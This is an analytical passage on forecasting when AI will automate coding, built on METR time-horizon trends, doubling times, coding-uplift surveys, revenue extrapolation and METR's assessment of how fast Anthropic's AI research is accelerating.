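| 1.6× | 23 months | 3 years |
| 3× | 15 months | 3 years |
| 10× | 9 months | 3 years |

The delay therefore ranges from nine months to three years, depending on how the dispute over algorithms is resolved. If the slowdown starts two years from now, it affects only the last year of progress, and the delay in the middle row falls to five months or one year.

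Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the case for the right-hand column. Becker works at METR, whose time horizons they forecast. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute:

growth of horizon = *k* × (growth of training compute + *r* × growth of experiment compute)

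Here *k* is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and *r* is how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. With researchers added as a separate input, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% rather than 50%.

A test of the model compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models. Within each family, the horizon rose with training compute at a fairly steady rate, with *k* about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times longer. The largest models fell somewhat below this trend, and the test covered only two families.

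They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth.

Their dates are now too late even as a baseline, because they start from a seven-month doubling time and horizons have since grown faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that the speedup in 2024–2025 happened without faster growth in compute, which suggests that new methods can partly replace compute growth. The model also excludes a feedback loop in which AI researchers speed up progress without more chips. For a forecaster who expects that loop to start before 2028, a later compute slowdown matters much less.

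### The jump in early 2026

Compute can also temporarily rise faster than its trend. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, its Mythos model represented about six months of progress in two months. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic may have made an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in training compute. His evidence is that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. He also considers it plausible that the result was a fluke or that Anthropic was catching up. Other possible explanations include more compute for experiments and help from AI in the research.

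The forecast depends heavily on what explains the jump. Suppose a milestone was 36 months away just before it. If the faster pace continues, the milestone arrives after 12 months. If Anthropic gained four months once and then returned to its old pace, the milestone arrives after 32 months. If Anthropic only trained a large model earlier than planned, progress may be slow until compute catches up with the old trend, and the milestone still arrives after 36 months.

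In November 2026, Epoch AI still described the public ECI as rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year since September 2024. That makes a lasting threefold speedup across the industry unlikely. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose index probably gives more weight to coding and other agentic tasks. Testing Todd's explanation would require training compute figures, which remain secret.

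## Extending capability trends to a milestone

To estimate when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster picks a measure of capability, estimates how fast it is rising, and decides what level the milestone requires, because growth in compute alone does not give a date. In forecasts of when AI will automate coding, the usual measure has been METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

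### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. The set it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Some tasks have no usable human time, and METR relies on an expert's estimate for most of those. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

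Each AI attempts every task about six to eight times. METR then fits a curve for that AI, relating its chance of success to the length of the task. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, since the chance of success is one half when *t* = *h*. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* is 1, and about a tenth if *β* is 0.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

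A 12-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. The AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

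The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code would often need less time. Each task must also be a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### How fast the horizon grows

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated shorter doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

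Part of the later speedup came from a change in the test tasks. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024.

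By then the tasks were becoming too easy. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and later built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

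A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at seven months. As a rough check, the horizon grew from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later, which is 4.8 doublings at 4.2 months each. The two horizons come from different tasks, but 4.2 months is close enough to 3.6 that a return to seven would look like a real slowdown rather than the default.

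The horizons are much less certain than their growth. The 12-hour estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon has a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the estimate dropped to about seven hours. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass also lowered the estimate, to nine hours, even though this can only improve the model's record. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer.

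These problems have a limited effect on a forecast. If METR overestimates the length of every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon is twice what it should be, but the doubling time is still correct. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for errors in the human times and for failed human attempts. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, although a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would shift the forecast date by about four months.

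A bias that changes with task length would distort the growth estimate more. If stronger programmers tended to take on the harder tasks, METR would underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian found that the scale is uneven in another way. They estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so growing from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than growing from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Any trend that starts with GPT-4, at about four minutes, includes this easy stretch. The recent growth from one hour to 27 hours does not, which is a reason to give it more weight. Nobody knows whether there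 are similar flat stretches, or steep ones, beyond the longest tasks in their data.

### Work that is hard to score

METR's November study also tested models on work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

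A plausible reason for the difference is that developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way. METR's earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on other work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths.

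*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism, comparing OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work with Naam's extrapolation of METR's data. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

Some of that gap comes from Naam's baseline of 26.7 hours, which he inferred from ECI scores. Two months later, METR's own tests gave about the same figure, but at 50% success, and an 80% horizon is normally several times shorter. Naam's critics also pointed out that no AI can reach 80% success if more than a fifth of the requests in a real workload are impossible as stated. But even a three-hour horizon, which METR's older tasks gave for the best model in April, is 15 times OpenAI's figure.

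A forecaster could correct for a constant 15-fold gap by adding 14 months, the time 3.9 doublings take at the present rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but if the slower growth continues, the gap will keep widening and METR's doubling time will be the wrong one to use for real work.

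### From today's horizon to a year of work

The basic extrapolation needs one formula:

wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

If the required horizon is a working year of 2,000 hours, reaching it from 27 hours takes a 74-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months, until autumn 2028. At seven months per doubling, it would take 43 months, until mid-2030.

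An AI that fails half the time would be a poor replacement for a programmer, so a forecaster may prefer the 80% horizon, which had reached about three hours by April 2026. A working year is 667 times as long, or 9.4 doublings. From April 2026, those doublings would take 34 months on the faster trend and 66 on the slower one, putting the milestone in early 2029 or autumn 2031. Requiring 80% success rather than 50% therefore delays the milestone by about four months on the faster trend and 15 on the slower one.

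Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% probably adds a longer delay than this. If the 80% horizon had kept doubling every 3.6 months since April, it would have reached 11.5 hours by November, less than a factor of three below the 50% horizon. But the gap was about tenfold for Opus 4.6 and more than fivefold for GPT-5. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so with both horizons measured at the same time, the delay would be 12 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. The extrapolated gap may be smaller because the three-hour figure for the 80% horizon comes from the old tasks and the 27-hour figure for the 50% horizon comes from the new ones.

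METR's figures are for public models. AI companies have stronger models in-house, so a milestone defined by what happens inside a company could arrive earlier than these dates by the length of the company's release delay.

### What horizon would count as an Automated Coder?

The definition of an Automated Coder (AC) does not require a horizon of one year. Kokotajlo originally required an 80% horizon of three years. In early 2026 he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the present rate.

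Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for AC and reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, while Lifland reduced his estimate to 4.5. The AI Futures Project reported that these changes, together with new data, moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's new threshold was a judgment about what coding agents seemed able to do, and someone else could have used the same model without lowering it.

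The case for a high threshold is that METR's tasks come with full instructions and automatic scoring, while a company's programmers spend time finding out what colleagues want and remembering why the code is the way it is. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. An AI might therefore need a horizon of years on tasks like METR's before a company could do without programmers.

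Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the best argument for a low threshold in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra points out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Nobody can usefully split up an hour of debugging, since each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project has parts that different people can build, and almost any project that takes years is a collection of smaller ones. In the extreme case, AIs that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some of them managing the others. Starting from a time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability, 80 hours is 4.7 doublings away, which gives a date of September 2027.

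Cotra doubts that dividing a large project into smaller tasks would work completely. People on such a project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing a six-month project well enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. But AIs can write far more documentation than a human team would tolerate, so their projects may be easier to divide than human ones. Experiments with large teams of agents should provide better evidence on this than tests on longer single tasks.

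### Exponential or superexponential growth

The formula above assumes ordinary exponential growth. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date). An S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, was not useful because the data showed no slowdown, so small changes in the measurements would produce very different ceilings.

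One argument for superexponential growth follows from Cotra's point about dividing projects. Extending the time horizon from one year to two may take hardly any new skills compared with extending it from one minute to two, so later doublings should come faster. Another argument is that if AI eventually matches skilled people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be unlimited. Exponential growth never reaches an unlimited horizon, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point, although this doesn't show that it will do so before AC.

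Doubling times have clearly become shorter since 2019, which fits either superexponential growth or a single change of pace around 2024. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable part of the compute budget. As of November 2026, growth had not slowed, but doubling times had not become shorter either. The current doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly longer than the 89 days that METR estimated in January for models since 2024.

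The superexponential curve published with AI 2027 was too steep. In August, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, and a commenter replied that the AI 2027 curve required four hours by the end of the year. The best model was still at about three hours in April 2026. This is evidence against that curve, whose doubling times shrank quickly from the start, but a gentler superexponential curve could still be right.

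Cotra's forecasts show how easily one measurement can mislead a forecaster. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, she guessed more than 100 hours. In November, METR estimated 27 hours using a new set of tasks. The new tasks are harder than the old ones, so this is not a clean test of her revision, but her January forecast now looks closer.

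To see what superexponential growth does to the dates, suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take *T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months. Even an infinite number would take only 10*T*, or three years when *T* is 3.6 months. The dates for the different thresholds are then:

| Required horizon | Starting from | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | 3.6 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter |
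|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year at 50% | 27 hours, November 2026 | July 2030 | October 2028 | April 2028 |
| 80 hours at 80% | 3 hours, April 2026 | January 2029 | September 2027 | June 2027 |
| 1 working year at 80% | 3 hours, April 2026 | October 2031 | February 2029 | March 2028 |
| 3 working years at 80% | 3 hours, April 2026 | September 2032 | July 2029 | May 2028 |

If growth is superexponential, the choice of threshold matters much less. Raising it from one year to three delays the forecast date by two months instead of five or six. But the whole forecast then depends on an assumed rate at which the doubling time shrinks, which nobody has measured well.

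The choice between the two shapes also matters less than it did in 2025, when it shifted Kokotajlo's forecast by five years. The horizon was shorter then, and his estimate of the doubling time was longer. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the choice now shifts the date for reaching his one-year threshold by about a year.

A forecaster who expects AI to speed up AI research has to avoid counting the same acceleration twice. AI's help may already account for some of the recent growth in horizons, so a forecast that extends a superexponential curve and then adds a separate feedback loop could include part of that help in both.

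### Coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project added two other methods in August 2026 because it is so unclear what horizon corresponds to AC. Its forecasters prefer the one that uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves only AI's contribution.

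Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, an uplift of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. These take about 21 months, so AC arrives in spring 2028.

He chose 2x from estimates that ranged from METR's 1.04x–1.2x, which METR believed was too low, to an average of 4x in an Anthropic staff survey. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, this means the amount above 1x doubled every two months. The forecasters lengthened that doubling time to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's more cautious views.

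The 20x threshold is also a judgment. The project's full model gives 32x, but he lowered it because AIs can complete some coding tasks less efficiently than people do. Using 32x would delay AC by less than four months. This low sensitivity to the threshold is the method's main attraction, and it arises because plausible thresholds for uplift are many fewer doublings apart than plausible thresholds for the time horizon.

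Its weakness is that uplift is hard to measure, and staff who like their tools may overestimate it. Controlled comparisons are rare. One, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), found that people using Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast on one task as people using Opus 4.6.

The other method uses the annualized revenue of the leading AI company. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. If ECI rises 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold a year. But they expect a slowdown and use five- to sevenfold as their median for current growth.

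For example, suppose that AC corresponds to annualized revenue of $1 trillion, an invented figure. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion at the end of July 2026, so it would need to grow 15-fold. That growth corresponds to a gain of 18 ECI points, which would take about 14 months at 15 points a year, so Anthropic would reach the threshold in autumn 2027. If revenue instead grew sixfold a year, it would take 18 months, until early 2028. Halving the threshold to $500 billion would make either date four or five months earlier.

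Revenue reflects messy work as well as clean tasks, and measuring it doesn't rely on programmers' own estimates of how much faster they work. Relating revenue to ECI instead of to date also lets a forecaster allow for slower data center construction. But revenue also depends on how much compute a company reserves for customers. If a company reached AC and kept the system for its own research, its revenue would not reflect the new ability.

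### When the methods agree

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date for AC. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the results, and he took the agreement as some reason for greater confidence. The agreement does justify some added confidence, because the methods are open to different errors. METR's tasks may be too clean, staff may exaggerate their uplift, and revenue may rise for commercial reasons. It would be a coincidence if these errors all moved the date in the same direction by the same amount.

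The three methods are less independent than they seem, because the same few people chose the inputs for all of them. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters. Each method also needs a threshold that nobody has observed. Raising the uplift threshold from 10x to 40x shifts that method's forecast by almost 11 months, and raising the time horizon threshold from 80 hours to three years shifts that method's forecast by 22 months. Someone who already firmly expected the milestone in 2028 could get that date from any of the three methods with reasonable inputs.

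The full versions of the methods also share a model of effective compute, so if compute growth slows or algorithms stop improving, all three dates move together. A better test would have separate teams choose the inputs for each method, without knowing the others' choices or seeing any dates until they had finished.

By November, Lifland and colleagues expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone than AC, to arrive before the date the uplift method gave for AC. They changed their forecast mainly because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which was not an input to any of the three methods.

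## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

There are two ways to estimate how much AI helps with AI research. One is to study how much faster people work when they use it. The other is to measure how much faster models are improving and infer how much AI must have helped. Estimates published in 2026 range from 1.04x to 13x, partly because people use "uplift" for different quantities.

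Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes the main kinds of uplift. A *serial* uplift of 3x means that a company using AI gets as much done as it would without AI if everyone thought, typed and held meetings three times as fast. A *parallel* uplift of 3x means that it gets as much done as it would without AI but with three times as many staff. This is worth less, because three people rarely get three times as much done as one. A forecast of overall progress needs the serial figure.

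Surveys often measure how much time AI saves on the work people happen to be doing, which can overstate how much it speeds up research. Suppose an engineer spends an hour with AI making ten charts that would take ten hours by hand. She is ten times faster at making charts, but without AI she would have made only the two she needed, in two hours, so her real gain is 2x.

### Experiments with programmers

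The best-known experiment found that AI slowed people down. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools are long out of date, but the developers' mistake is still relevant because much of the later evidence is self-reported.

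METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original group, a speedup of about 1.2x, and by 4% for the new group, or 1.04x. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group.

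METR thinks both figures are probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

An experiment can miss most of the speedup from AI if developers withhold the few tasks that AI helps with most. For example, ten tasks might each take ten hours by hand. With AI, seven of them take nine hours each and the other three take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 66, a speedup of 1.5x. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the measured total falls from 70 hours to 63, a speedup of 1.1x.

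METR judged that the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the developers missing from the study are the heaviest users of AI, and they probably resemble the staff of an AI company more than the others do. Task times were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, because they often did unrelated work while waiting.

METR's later comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 avoided some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. It found a 1.8x gain from using the newer model, but because both models are strong, this doesn't measure the total uplift from AI.

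### Surveys and work records

When METR surveyed technical workers in the first half of 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for the increase in the value of their work, from 1.4x to 2x depending on the question. They put the increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey, possibly because they had the 2025 experiment in mind.

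Estimates based on work records rely less on people's memory. A METR researcher collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, during January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time people had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. These figures leave out work done without the agent, and they include unnecessary tasks, such as making extra charts.

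Anthropic's surveys of its own staff produced higher estimates than METR's experiments. In April 2026, the average estimate of the productivity uplift from Mythos Preview was 4x. Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had not published the question or explained what "productivity" meant, and guessed that the serial uplift was about 1.55x. An earlier survey, for Opus 4.6, had 16 respondents, whose estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%. In May, METR reviewed the survey evidence in Anthropic's February risk report and found it weak, citing the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

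By October the reported speedup was 12x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this figure came from informal Slack polls, in which staff used emoji reactions to report how much the most capable internal model sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A rough estimate of the gain assumes that coding and all other work matter equally, so that useful output is √(code × other work). If AI helps only with coding, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output, or twice the output if half of that code is padding.

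OpenAI asked its researchers a better question, about what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount. To answer, researchers have to weigh AI against other resources, which discourages careless claims that AI makes them many times more productive. Tadepalli doubts that people who claim to be 12 times as productive would also say they are 1,100% more productive, though the two are equivalent.

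### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Unlike the evidence above, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how fast the models themselves are improving, using data from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main details. From August 12 to October 29, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

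METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the team reached this conclusion.

The published evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit about equally well.

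When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggests either Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later pace look faster than it is.

The data on unreleased models are the most useful addition to what outsiders already knew. METR dated each of these models by when most employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone fit a single jump with Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but the internal models do not fit that pattern. This counts against the idea that the jump in early 2026 was only a one-time gain from a larger training run.

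METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speedup. Using the AECI estimate, AI's contribution to the extra pace is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The 80% figure is a judgment, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share of the speedup. Brinsa describes one researcher who said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

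Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement. Anthropic also canceled a planned check on how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

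Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and one of its leading indicators implied 1.97. Both organizations drew on the same internal data, so their agreement adds only modest confidence, mainly by making it less likely that METR misread the data.

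Anthropic's safety policy also sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at a factor of two, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had reasons to care how the result looked. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

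### From overall acceleration to labor uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much labor uplift would double the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has four steps, each with its own assumption.

1. AI caused the doubling, and training compute kept growing at its old rate.
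2. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, and only the algorithms have sped up. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of the old growth, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast, because ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. If they supplied half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x, partly because AI may not have caused the whole speedup.
3. Finding better algorithms takes labor and experiment compute, which matter equally: algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labor × experiment compute). If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, or 4x to 9x.
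4. Ideas get harder to find. After months of fast progress the easier improvements are gone, so keeping up the pace takes more labor than reaching it did. Cotra's estimate for the uplift needed now is about 10x.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain. Suppose, for example, that each further gain in algorithms takes 25% more research effort than it would have on the old trend. Then a 2.5-fold speedup needs 3.1 times the effort, and squaring that gives a required uplift of 9.8x. If each gain takes 50% more effort, the required uplift is 14x.

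The middle steps matter at least as much. In the table below, training compute grows 5× a year, overall progress doubles, and ideas are assumed not to get harder to find. The three columns on the right use different weights on labor, all within the range that Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible. With a weight of 0.7, for example, algorithmic progress is proportional to labor^0.7 × experiment compute^0.3.

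| Yearly algorithmic gain before the speedup | Speedup needed in algorithms | Labor uplift, weight 0.7 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 5.4x | 11x | 29x | 280x |
| 3× | 3.5x | 6x | 12x | 63x |
| 10× | 2.7x | 4x | 7x | 27x |

Nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift of 63x or 280x, so if experiments matter much more than labor, as in the right-hand column, AI labor probably did not double the pace of progress. Either something else contributed or the true acceleration is smaller than 2x. The required uplift also depends on the long-disputed size of algorithmic gains. With equal weights, it is 7x if those gains are 10x a year and 12x if they are 3x a year.

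Redwood Research's own best guess is a weight of 0.55 on labor, with algorithms supplying two-thirds of progress:

overall acceleration = ⅔ × (labor uplift^0.55 × experiment compute relative to trend^0.45) + ⅓

If experiment compute stays on trend, a labor uplift of 4x makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of 5.3x. Redwood Research understood the AI Futures Project's model to require an uplift of about 8x for a doubling. Anthropic said in April that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which suggests 40x if the 4x from its survey meant serial uplift. In Redwood's formula, an uplift of 40x would make progress 5.4 times as fast, so Anthropic was either using a very different model or not treating its survey answers as serial uplift.

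Cotra finds it striking that 10x is so close to the 12x in the Slack polls, but the match is weaker support than it looks. Staff were reporting on their own tasks, and if 12x is taken literally, Redwood's formula gives an overall acceleration of 2.9x. That is compatible with METR's 2x only if ideas have become considerably harder to find or the poll answers are too high. The earlier surveys suggest that the answers may be too high.

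If the true acceleration is 1.4x, METR's lower estimate, Redwood's formula implies a labor uplift of only 2.4x, even if AI caused all of the acceleration. An acceleration of 2x would imply more than double that uplift, and the difference between 1.4x and 2x comes from choices in a benchmark analysis.

### Did AI cause the speedup?

AI blogger Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, then changed his mind. His objections concern how much of the speedup comes from AI, and each points to a lower labor uplift than Cotra's estimate.

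Tadepalli's best argument is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, which is used to test ideas. Anthropic would have had good reason to expand experiment compute, since researchers who produce more ideas need more chips to test them. He calculates that doubling it relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by 1.24x with no help from AI. Redwood's formula gives the same figure, since 2^0.45 is 1.37 and ⅔ × 1.37 + ⅓ is 1.24.

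In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he goes further and supposes that Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion to the uplift. AI's share of the acceleration then falls below 50%. The same formula gives these combinations for an overall doubling:

| Experiment compute relative to trend | Labor uplift needed | Share of the speedup that labor uplift would produce alone |
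|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.3x | 100% |
| 2x | 3.0x | 55% |
| 2.5x | 2.5x | 44% |

The arithmetic is right, but the last column depends on how one assigns credit. In the bottom row, labor alone would produce 44% of the speedup and compute alone 34%. The remaining 22% appears only when both rise together. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is also an indirect cause of the compute contribution.

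The distinction matters for a forecast because an improved model can raise labor uplift across a company within weeks, while extra experiment compute has to come from new data centers or from other uses. A speedup that needs both will be harder to repeat than one that needs only labor uplift. Whether it would lead to further speedups depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

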